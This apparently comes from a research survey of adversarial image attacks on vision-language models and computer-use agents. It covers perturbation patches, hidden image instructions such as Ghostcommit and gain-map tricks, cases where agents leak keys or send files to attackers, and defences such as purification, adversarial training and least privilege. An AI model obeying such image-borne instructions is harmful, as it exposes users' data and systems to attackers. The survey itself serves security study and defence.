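Transfer attacks need large perturbations. Across six open models, PRAFAttack's average success rate fell from 62% to 23% when the perturbation size was reduced from 16 steps to 8. At 4 steps, every transfer attack tested against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol was weak. An attacker without the weights can make current closed models misdescribe a picture, but not with the nearly invisible changes that work when the attacker has the weights.

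### Cisco's blurred text

Cisco's researchers tried to transfer the content of written text rather than the identity of an object. They first measured when models follow text in images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 prompts requesting harmful content as black text on white and told four models to follow the text in the image. This is a jailbreak test, because the person who submits the image wants the harmful answer. The researchers had also switched off the guardrails that Microsoft's Azure puts around the closed models it hosts.

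Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46.6% of the prompts when given as ordinary text, 16.4% when shown as images with letters 20 pixels high, and 0.7% when the researchers heavily blurred those images. They also used two open embedding models, which turn images and text into comparable vectors, to measure the distance between each image and its text. Conditions that increased this distance lowered the attack success rate on all four target models. Across font sizes, the correlations between distance and success rate were between −0.71 and −0.93.

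In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) used this relationship in reverse. They took images with tiny, rotated or blurred text and optimised a perturbation of up to 32 steps that brought each image closer to its text in four open embedding models. They then gave the altered images to the target models, whose weights the method does not use.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara report the often-quoted rise from 0% to 28% on Claude for heavily blurred images, but the 0% is a result of how they chose the prompts. They picked 50 that had worked as text on both GPT-4o and Claude and had failed on both as degraded images, so the starting rate on those two models had to be zero. The 28% is 14 of 50 images, and with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere between about 17% and 42%.

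Even so, the perturbation probably did affect the heavily blurred images. The paper doesn't report a second run of the unaltered images to show how many succeed by chance, but Claude had complied with only 0.7% of all heavily blurred images. Its empty responses also fell from 39 to 14, which suggests that it could now read text it couldn't read before. The rise from 0% to 22% for text rotated by 90 degrees is weaker evidence. Claude had complied with 9.2% of those images before any selection, so more of the new successes could be ordinary variation between runs.

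Making text readable did not always make the model obey it. With letters 6 pixels high, GPT-4o's failures to read the text fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. Mistral-Large-3 already complied with 86% of the images that combined blur, noise and low contrast, and the perturbation lowered that rate to 74%.

Cisco concludes on its blog that such images could pass filters that extract text and still reach the model as readable instructions. That is plausible, but the paper did not evaluate detection-based defences. The perturbation is also twice as large as in the attacks on descriptions, and it took about two and a half hours to compute for each image. A person would see a page of blurred writing. The study shows that an attacker can restore the meaning of text for a closed model using only open ones. However, the text was already in the picture,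 and the models did not have to produce any exact output.

### Exact commands do not

Making a model issue a specific tool call is harder than making it misdescribe an image, because many wordings can convey the wrong description, but a tool call fails if one character of the tool's name is missing. Chen and colleagues tested whether existing attacks could make current models issue a harmful tool call or reveal private information while the user was asking for something else. Two methods that optimise perturbations on surrogate models scored 0% on every model, open and closed. Some earlier attacks that had worked on closed systems in their original tests did not work reliably on these newer models and harder goals.

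Chen and colleagues suspect that attacks fail to transfer because the models have so many possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 outputs, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000³⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ different texts of 30 tokens, and the attacker needs one particular text. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence images also failed to transfer, and malicious image patches have failed on models they were not optimised against. These tests found no imperceptible image that forced an exact command on a closed model, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

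Visible text in the image succeeded where perturbations failed. Conventional written instructions succeeded at most 18% of the time on the closed models. Chen and colleagues' attack puts a single line of text at the top of the image and uses queries to refine the wording. It produced the harmful tool call at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 82% on three open models. Some of the successful wordings also worked on other models and for other user questions, so an attacker may not need to query the victim's exact system.

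Keeping a model's weights secret protects against precise commands only if the attacker depends on a perturbation. An attacker who writes the command as text in the image doesn't need the weights to compute a gradient. Anyone who looks at the image can read that text, but an attacker can hide text in the pixels that survive resizing, as Trail of Bits did, also without the weights.

### Re-encoding, cropping and unknown resizing

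Before a picture reaches the model, a website may compress it, an app may crop it to a square and a service may shrink it. These changes affect each attack mechanism differently.

A transparency attack survives cropping and resizing because both pictures in the file change in the same way. Converting the file to JPEG defeats the attack because JPEG has no alpha channel. The converted file contains only one picture, so the person and the model see the same thing.

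An attack that uses text in an image depends mainly on the text's size and contrast. JPEG compression removes fine detail and can erase letters that differ only slightly from their background. Strong black letters survive compression better, but they still have to be large enough. In the first Cisco study, the success rate on Claude was 1.2% with letters 6 pixels high, 10.5% at 8 pixels and 21.6% at 10, with little change above that. A service that shrinks a picture to a third of its width would therefore reduce 20-pixel letters to less than 7 pixels, a size at which the attack rarely works. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on Claude and Mistral but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged.

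Image-scaling attacks that rely on a few altered pixels are the most fragile. If a website crops a few columns from the image or changes its size, the resizing software samples different points, and most miss the pixels the attacker prepared. Instructions drawn as broad areas of light and dark, like those of Zhao and colleagues, do not have this weakness.

Attackers can prepare a perturbation for unknown cropping and resizing by optimising it over many random versions T of the image:

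minimise the average over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), t)

V-Attack crops the image to between 75% and 100% of its area in each round and resizes it. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten different crops. A shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, so gradients from different crops can differ sharply. When two crops shared less than about 80% of their combined area, their gradients had a similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that helps in every crop and cancels much of the rest.

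The success rates on closed models already reflect whatever resizing those services apply, since the images had to pass through it, but not compression by a website before the image reaches the model. Making an image more robust can also make the attack easier to notice. When Cui and colleagues required their image to work after shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the noise turned into shapes a person could see.

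A perturbation that forces an exact command tolerates the least error, because every token has to be very likely. If image compression lowers each token's probability from 99% to 95%, the chance that the model samples a 30-token tool call in full falls from 74% to 21%. An attack that only needs a false description could still work after the same compression, because the model can word the description differently and still name the wrong object.

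## How a misread image becomes a compromised system

The damage from a misread image depends on whether a person relies on the model's answer, a program acts on it, or nobody uses it. Studies of agents count success at different points between the misreading and the damage, so an attack success rate of 85% can describe less damage than a rate of 20%.

### Four levels of effect

An attack can reach four levels:

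1. The model misperceives the image, so that it takes in something different from what the user sees.
2. Its output changes. The model writes something it would not otherwise have written, such as a false description or a command.
3. The surrounding software accepts the output as an action. It recognises a valid click, command or tool call and tries to carry it out.
4. The environment changes. A file disappears, a service stops or an email arrives in a stranger's inbox.

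Researchers usually have to infer the first level from the second by asking the model what it sees, but a model may detect hidden text without mentioning it. The later levels are easier to observe, but fewer attacks reach them. Zhao and colleagues' web agents, for example, reported a hidden instruction in up to two thirds of runs but took the action the attacker wanted in only about 4%.

### Which levels count as a compromise

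Security engineers try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means nobody changes data or settings without permission, and availability means people can use data and services when they need them. An attack compromises a system if it removes one of these properties from something the owner wants to protect.

Misperception alone does not meet this definition, because it exists only as numbers inside the model. A changed output usually doesn't meet it either. For example, a slanted answer about a share-price chart leaves the chart and the user's files intact, although someone might argue that it violates the integrity of the user's information. If the user then sells the shares, the attack resembles fraud more than a break-in.

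A model's output alone can still harm availability. Some VMA images made a model write until it reached its token limit, which used up a service's computing time without any tool call. In content moderation, a wrong answer can also pass through the remaining levels almost at once, because another program publishes whatever the model labels harmless.

At the third level, an accepted command that then fails does the owner no harm. An operator should still treat it as a security incident, since a mistyped command or a misplaced window may be all that stopped the attack.

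Most compromises happen at the fourth level, but some changes there, such as an unwanted browser tab, are only a nuisance. Whether confidentiality is lost also depends on who receives the information, so an agent that copies a private key into another folder has prepared a theft but not completed it. In the Gemini CLI case, confidentiality was clearly lost because the calendar data reached the attacker, even though no file on the user's computer had to change.

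An agent acting as a confused deputy may perform only a single action for the attacker, rather than give the continuing control of the machine that "compromised" often suggests. That action can make further actions possible, as with the extra administrator account in DeepKeep's InkJect demonstration.

### Malicious image patches

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether part of a screen could make an agent write a complete harmful program. Their malicious image patches are perturbed areas of a desktop background or of a picture in a social media post. The agent used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models and ran in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer.

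At each step, this agent takes a screenshot. A separate program, the screen parser, draws numbered boxes around buttons, text and pictures, and writes a list of them. The model receives the marked screenshot, the list, the user's request and a record of earlier steps. It then writes Python code, which the environment runs.

The attacker controls only one patch, about a seventh of the screenshot in these tests. Gradients cannot pass back through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues ran it first and optimised the patch on the marked screenshot. They chose an area that contained no boxes and checked regularly that the perturbation had not caused any to appear. They also replaced the resizing step with an approximation that gradients can pass through. They ran projected gradient descent until the model gave every token of the target program a probability above 99%.

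One of the two target programs, 33 tokens long, overloads the computer's memory, which is an attack on availability. The other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired. An attacker could replace that website with one containing further instructions for the agent.

Optimising a patch for one request and one screen took 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 on the social media page. The patch always worked on that combination and often worked with other requests. It never worked on other screens, even though it stayed in the same place and only the desktop icons or the surrounding posts differed.

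Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screens together, which took 20,000 steps for the desktop and 28,000 for social media. The table gives the range of success rates on requests and screens not used in the optimisation. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples according to the probabilities it assigns to each token.

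| Test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same screen parser | 100% | 75–90% |
| Unseen screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Patch met after several steps of a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

In the last test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on a social media site, which the agent needed between one and ten steps to reach. At temperature 1, a setting that makes the agent's behavior more random, it failed to reach the site in four out of five runs, so the attack would often fail at that setting because the agent never got there.

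Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch against three versions of Llama 3.2, which took about 74,000 steps. The patch worked at least 92% of the time on each of them. It failed on a fourth version that they had left out of the optimisation, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction training, even though the instruction-trained version of that model was among the three. Schaeffer and colleagues had found some transfer between closely related models, but their images did not have to make a model produce an exact text.

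These success rates belong to the second level, because Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's text exactly matched the target program. In an environment that runs the model's Python directly, such text should usually lead to the action. But the test screens favoured the attacker, because icons never covered the patch and the manipulated post always came first in the feed.

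Aichberger and colleagues mention theft of user data as a possible use of the attack, but they tested only the two programs above. They assume the attack would also work for other harmful actions the agent can perform. That is plausible for programs of similar length, but a longer program gives the model more tokens to get wrong.

### AgentHijack: where attempts are lost

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed such attacks through to the resulting file changes and stopped services. They put perturbed 700-by-500-pixel patches on two kinds of web page, a project site on GitHub Pages and a copy of a Chinese technical blog. An agent visited the page while doing a harmless job for its user. They combined fifteen attack goals, two pages and four harmless jobs into 120 cases, and ran each case once on each of five open models.

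Each attack aimed to make the agent open a terminal, the window for typed commands, and enter a particular command. The commands were designed to breach confidentiality by copying the user's private login key to a folder meant for the attacker, integrity by adding an unauthorised shortcut to a settings file, or availability by deleting course notes or stopping a network service.

Liu and colleagues measured three rates. A text hit means that the model's output contained the full target command, an accepted action means that the agent's software recognised it, and a changed environment means that a check afterwards found the intended effect:

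| Model | Text hit | Accepted action | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

None of the attacks on UI-TARS changed anything, although a study that measured only text would have ranked it as the most vulnerable model. In the live tests, it clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same actions. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting, while Aguvis tended to produce explanations or malformed command fragments. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

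The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% has two causes, which the experiment does not separate. First, Liu and colleagues describe the text hits as an offline measure, taken on stored screenshots, whereas the actions come from live runs in which a browser displayed the patch. Rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes can all damage the perturbation before the model receives it. Second, some attempts failed because the output was not in the format the agent's software expects.

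After the software accepted an action, the attack could still fail because the wrong window was active, the steps came in the wrong order or the agent lacked permission. More than half of the accepted actions failed for one of these reasons. Part of the protection therefore came from the agents' mistakes, and a more capable agent might carry out the attacker's command as reliably as the user's.

The attack depended heavily on the patch's position, which an attacker usually cannot control on a stranger's screen. In a separate test, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the coordinates used in training, but in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions around that point.

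The overall rate of 20.3% also depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 cases with a changed environment. Without it, the rate is 11.5%. The attacks were white-box, with each patch optimised on the model it would attack. Pixel values could change by up to about 32 steps out of 255, well above the level at which people looking for changes usually notice them. All four harmless jobs required a terminal, so the agent already had a reason to open one. An agent asked only to summarise a page would have to open a terminal that its task didn't require.

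The private key attack counted as successful once the key was copied to the attacker's folder on the same machine. The attacker would still have to collect the copy, so the attack changes the environment but does not yet breach confidentiality. Deleting the notes and stopping the service do immediate damage.

In one successful run, the agent opened the terminal, copied the target file and then went back to its original job of installing a program. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong.

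### When the user and the agent see different facts

An agent can also cause harm by doing its user's task correctly with the wrong information. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) achieve this in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* with the gain map, a part of some photo files. These files hold an ordinary picture, called the base, and the gain map controls how much viewing software brightens or darkens each pixel for high dynamic range (HDR) screens, which can show brighter highlights than ordinary ones. Automated systems often read only the base.

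With brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a viewer that applies the full gain g shows

shown value = (base value + 1/64) × 2^g − 1/64

The constant 1/64 is the one Shen and colleagues chose. It lets the gain brighten even a black pixel. To show a chosen picture, the attacker solves for g at every pixel:

g = log₂[(shown value + 1/64) / (base value + 1/64)]

If the base is white (1) and the user should see dark grey (0.1), g is about −3.1. Like the transparency calculation, this one needs no queries to the model. But a gain map can hold separate values for red, green and blue, so the two pictures can be unrelated colour photographs, and the method works in JPEG files. Across 400 images, the displayed picture matched the intended one with an average PSNR of 43 dB, a typical error of about 2 steps out of 255.

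The attack requires the user to open the file in an HDR viewer with the gain map still intact. Without the gain map, the user sees the same base picture as the agent. Shen and colleagues set the file to apply the full gain on any display that can go at least 1% brighter than ordinary white, so the base picture stays hidden at most HDR brightness settings.

The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases against five coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each tested on 120 tasks such as sending emails and scheduling appointments. In one example, the user saw one email address in a picture but Codex read another, so it sent a budget file to the attacker.

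The rates are far higher than AgentHijack's because the agent does not have to abandon or add to its task. It sends the email the user requested, but to the wrong recipient. When the base contains only a false address, the model has no suspicious instruction to refuse. All runs used isolated workspaces and local services, so no real user lost data.

The same mismatch let harmful pictures through when the agents checked images before publishing them. At least 98% of these attempts succeeded on four of the five agents, and about 32% succeeded on the fifth. Shen and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies, and a large social media platform confirmed it, rated it high severity and paid them a reward.

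### A PNG that coding assistants followed

In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, published Ghostcommit, an attack that hides an instruction where reviewers rarely look. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS, describes two stages of the attack.

The attacker first opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. It adds a file of coding conventions and a PNG image that the file refers to. The instruction is in the image. A human reviewer sees only that the change includes an image file and usually doesn't open it, while automated reviewers skip images by default. Once the maintainers accept the change, the image stays in the project.

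Later, a developer asks a coding assistant to write a routine program. The assistant reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It copies the contents of a file that holds passwords and access keys into the new code as a series of numbers. Tools that search code for leaked passwords do not decode the numbers, but the attacker can do so as soon as the developer publishes the code.

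The attack reaches the last of the four levels. The assistant changes the project's files, and that change causes a loss of confidentiality once it is published. The instruction does not need faint lettering or a perturbation, because it goes unnoticed as long as nobody opens the image.

Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 recent pull requests in 300 of the most active public projects. NSFOCUS reports that 73% of the accepted requests had received no substantive review from a person or a program. This makes the first stage plausible, although a stranger's pull request may get closer attention than one from a regular contributor.

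Whether the attack worked depended on the coding tool the model ran in. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet read the image and leaked the secrets when it ran inside Cursor and Antigravity. Inside Claude Code, the same model read the same conventions but refused, explaining that passing on secrets would be wrong. Every model tested in Claude Code refused.

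A coding tool decides which files the model loads, which files it should trust and what rules it follows. In this case, those decisions determined whether the attack stopped at the first level or reached the fourth. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the results show that the leak is possible in two tools but not how often it happens.

### Images that spread themselves

In the attacks above, an image affects only the agents that come across it. A self-spreading image also makes each hijacked agent pass it on to others. Gu and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, called Agent Smith, in 2024. According to Aichberger and colleagues, a single adversarial image compromised one agent, and the unwanted behaviour then spread through a network of agents. The attack perturbed the whole image, and the agents received it directly as input.

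Malicious image patches remove the second condition, since an agent only has to take a screenshot that includes the patch. Aichberger and colleagues note that a patch could make an agent like, comment on or share the post that contains it, which would turn the image into a computer worm. They did not test this, and neither of their two target programs shares anything.

A worm keeps growing only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average:

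n × p > 1

Here n is the number of other agents that see the shared image and p is the chance that it hijacks one of them. At AgentHijack's overall rate of 20.3%, five other agents would be enough. But that rate applies to agents running the exact model the patch was made for. If only one agent in ten uses that model, the image has to reach about fifty agents, and each of them has to display it at the right coordinates.

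Most of these obstacles don't arise when identical agents exchange image files directly, as in Agent Smith. People on the public internet use different models and screens, and the patches' failure on an unseen version of Llama 3.2 suggests that a perturbation would spread poorly there. Readable text in an image would be less affected by these differences.

An image can do widespread damage without copying itself. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents reach hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. This holds only if the image reaches all those users, which would be hard for a single post or advertisement.

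### Evidence of use outside research

All the successful attacks above took place in researchers' own tests, and the sources consulted contain no confirmed case of a real attacker using a manipulated image to compromise a system through a VLM. But attackers do use hidden text against agents.

The best evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers store software and discuss changes to it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, pull requests and comments for text that the website does not display but an agent receives. Most of these items were posted between June and September 2026. They found 2,281 passages addressed to AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Most of the others were harmless, such as notes that projects had left for their own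 agents.

In a fifth of the 43 attacks, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, and so must have studied the project's setup. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, they instructed the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to where a later step could expose it.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments. As long as agents still receive such comments, attackers have an easier method than manipulating images, but they may turn to images if more projects strip the comments out.

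*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes a smaller case that also involved text. In October 2026, the company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious software package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but could not determine how the file had got there.

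In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a self-represented plaintiff had hidden prompt injections in court filings, then hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that white text on a white page could influence an AI tool that summarises filings. Hidden text like this is not an image-based attack if the tool reads it from the document's text layer.

The lack of confirmed image cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Nakibly and Babo's search covered hidden text, so it would have missed an instruction inside a PNG, like Ghostcommit's. Attacks through a VLM also leave few traces, so victims may not have recognised some of them.

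## Which general defences work, and how far

Developers can aim for one of three guarantees: the image is clean when it reaches the model, small changes to the image do not change the model's answer, or a misled model can do little harm. No single update removes the weakness, and each defence covers only some attacks.

### Cleaning the image

JPEG compression and rounding pixel values (bit-depth reduction) disturb the small, precise differences between many pixel values that a perturbation relies on. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested both defences on perturbations of up to 16 steps that made an image-editing agent follow the attacker's plan. The agent ran on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and the attacker had its weights. The attack succeeded in 94.2% of cases without a defence, 3.6% after JPEG compression and 2.9% after rounding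 to 16 levels.

This attacker had not prepared for either defence. When Chang and colleagues also penalised differences between the altered image and its compressed copy, the success rate after JPEG compression rose to 8.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can go further and include the cleaning step D in the calculation:

minimise L(f(D(x + δ), q), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

As with resizing and unknown cropping, the attacker can replace a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation and average over random versions. Rounding to 16 levels looks especially weak against this approach because the levels are 17 steps apart, so an attacker with a budget of 16 steps can push almost any pixel value to a neighbouring level.

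Adaptive attacks are designed to take the defence into account. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *MMCert* that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defences supported only by experiments, with adversarial training as an exception. Testing a defence without adaptive attacks shows only that it stops ready-made attack images. Such a defence still helps against someone who sends the same image to many services, but the test gives little evidence that it would stop an attacker who targets one product.

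#### Adding noise

Another simple defence adds random noise to the image before the model receives it. Results for this defence seem to conflict. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that random noise as large as the attack's budget of 4 steps gave the CLIP encoder no protection. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, however, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that noise raised an attacked LLaVA model's scores from almost zero to about the level of specially trained models.

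The two studies' results may differ because they used different amounts of noise, although they also used different tasks. According to the first paper, adversarial images are "falsely stable", so a little noise hardly moves their vectors. Malik and colleagues used stronger noise and found that the vectors of attacked images moved much more than those of ordinary images, mostly back towards the vector of the original. The similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and its original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

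Their attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, which makes this a better test than most. But Malik and colleagues report that the defence does not protect against an adaptive attacker who has full knowledge of the system.

#### Redrawing the image

Purification uses a generative model to remove the perturbation. The usual choice is a diffusion model, which developers train to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The purifier first mixes the image x with random noise z,

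noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. If a is close to 1, much of the perturbation survives. If it is close to 0, the diffusion model has to invent most of the picture. A face may still look like a face afterwards, but a purifier that redraws an invoice could change a digit without any attacker's help.

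*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) looks for the smallest amount of noise that is enough to purify each image. Such purifiers need no changes to the VLM, so a developer can put one in front of a closed model. Their main practical drawback is the amount of computation they need, which *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) criticises in earlier methods. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes methods that clean the encoder's vectors instead of the pixels, but these require access to the encoder.

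Compression, noise and purification all target fine patterns. They have little effect on large letters or on Zhao and colleagues' broad shapes of light and dark, which the software processes as ordinary picture content. Attacks that depend on a mismatch between two views need other remedies, such as a single opaque copy or ScaleGuard.

### Detecting the attack

A detector blocks an image or lets it through without changing it. The simplest detectors filter the text that OCR software extracts, but lettering like InkJect's can evade them.

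A VLM can serve as the detector instead. Chang and colleagues asked one to flag any instruction, warning or hidden content in an image. It flagged between 88% and 100% of images with readable instructions, depending on the wording. It flagged only 14% of those with a plain optimised perturbation, where the instruction is faint noise and there is little writing to detect. For variants of the perturbation, the rate was at most 52%.

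Another problem is that when attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Nakibly and Babo found hidden-text attacks in about one in 3.3 million items on GitHub. If attack images were as rare, a detector that caught every one but also flagged 0.1% of harmless images would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. People would soon stop checking the alarms. A product can tolerate more false alarms if a flag only triggers a minor precaution, such as asking the user before the next tool call.

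### Training the model to withstand perturbations

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Its objective contains an attack inside the usual training problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ, q), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and y is the correct answer. In each round, the training software searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite it. The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. Malik and colleagues used three steps of projected gradient descent for each training image, so every update required several extra passes through the model.

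Malik and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images per dataset. FARE, an earlier method, briefly retrains CLIP but keeps its vectors close to the originals, so developers can swap the new encoder into an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues instead took an encoder that had learned from adversarial examples during large-scale pretraining on images and captions, and trained the rest of the VLM around it. The table shows average scores on unaltered images and under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8 steps. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions.

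| Version | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the whole VLM's other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best version of adversarial training lowered the model's caption score by about 8% on ordinary images but raised it considerably under attack. The attack still cut the score by more than half, so adversarial training reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

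The averages don't show the loss of accuracy on questions about text, which matters for agents because they often read screens and documents. On unaltered images, accuracy on these questions fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE. The adversarially pretrained encoder reached 39.0%, but fell to 16.4% under the strongest attack.

Adversarial training has to start with the encoder. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a VLM that used ordinary CLIP, its caption score on unaltered images fell to 54.8 and its performance under attack was zero. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also recommends starting early, because brief adversarial retraining of CLIP sharply reduced its performance on unaltered images.

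These experiments mostly measured whether an attack could spoil an answer. For an agent, it matters more whether an attacker can make the model produce specific text. Malik and colleagues tested this on 25 images with three target captions each, allowing 10,000 rounds per attempt. The attack succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. FARE gave some protection at 4 steps but little at 8, whereas the new versions resisted at both budgets. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the test used captions rather than tool calls.

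The budget limits how far such results apply. Malik and colleagues trained with 4 steps and tested with up to 8, but the transfer attacks on closed models use 16 and AgentHijack's patches use about 32. *LORE* (2025) reports that training with a larger budget often causes a sharp drop in normal performance. An attacker who doesn't expect anyone to look at the image also has no reason to stay within any budget.

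### Proving that small changes have no effect

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the result, whatever method the attacker uses. The most practical technique for large networks is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The guaranteed radius is

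R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that give the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every perturbation with √(Σ δ_i²) < R.

A VLM can word the same answer in countless ways, so a plain majority vote doesn't work. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model that sorts the answers into classes. It can label them as harmful or harmless, or group those with the same meaning. A robot with a fixed list of commands needs no such judge, since each command is already a class. The judge may make mistakes. If it confuses two classes equally often in both directions, with an error rate e below one half, the true share follows from the measured share q:

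p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

When q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so the radius calculated from q remains valid. This assumes the errors are symmetrical, but an attacker who can also fool the judge might make them asymmetrical.

Seferis and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests together with noisy images (σ = 0.5) and used Google's Gemma 2 to judge its answers. If all of 10,000 noisy copies led to a harmless answer, p would be at least 0.9993 at their confidence level, and R would be about 1.6, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

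That radius is small compared with the attacks. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image by 4 steps has a length of

(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

The certificate would cover a change of only about 1 step at every value. If the change is confined to a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, the same radius allows between 4 and 5 steps at each value, because fewer values contribute to the length of the change.

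Increasing σ enlarges the radius only if the model can still answer. A σ of 0.5 is about 128 steps out of 255, enough noise to make most documents unreadable. The experiment did not reveal this problem because a model can refuse a harmful request without seeing the picture. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays in the same class. For one of the harmful requests, the model complied most of the time even with random noise, so there was no refusal to certify.

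Certification also takes time. On four A100 graphics processors, it took about 38 seconds with 1,000 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100, and 1.6 seconds with up to about 50. However, 100 copies gave only about half the radius that 10,000 gave.

Other certificates assume a limit on how many pixels the attacker changes, rather than on the total size of the change. MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, gives the model random subsets of the input and takes a majority vote. If the attacker changes only a few pixels, most subsets contain few of them, however large the changes are. This works better against a patch than against faint noise across the whole image. Wang and colleagues tested the method on road segmentation and emotion recognition, not on VLMs.

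### Limiting what a misled model can do

Restricting a model's permissions works regardless of how the image misled it. David C advises limiting the damage instead of relying on recognising every malicious input, and OpenAI's March 2026 guidance includes the same advice, according to a summary by the security vendor Penligent.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Tenten, a software company, recommends read-only access by default, with separate permissions for writing, deleting, deploying software and sending messages outside the organisation. It also recommends short-lived login credentials and a record of all tool calls. *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, by the training company Collab365, describes similar controls for OpenAI's model. Administrators can restrict which websites and desktop applications the model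 uses, as well as uploads and downloads.

Least privilege helps less when the task itself needs dangerous permissions. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages, open strangers' attachments and send replies. The rule that David C cites would remove the assistant's permission to send anything while it processes a stranger's image, but this would be noticeably inconvenient for the user.

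#### Asking the user

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early agent that worked from screenshots, lists active monitoring and confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's protections. A confirmation prompt helps only if it lets the user see that something is wrong. Tenten recommends showing the action's target, scope and expected effect.

In the gain-map attack, the user wanted to send the file, so they would have approved a confirmation prompt that read "Send this email?" A prompt showing the full address would have given them a chance to spot the mismatch, though someone who approves dozens of actions a day may stop reading the prompts.

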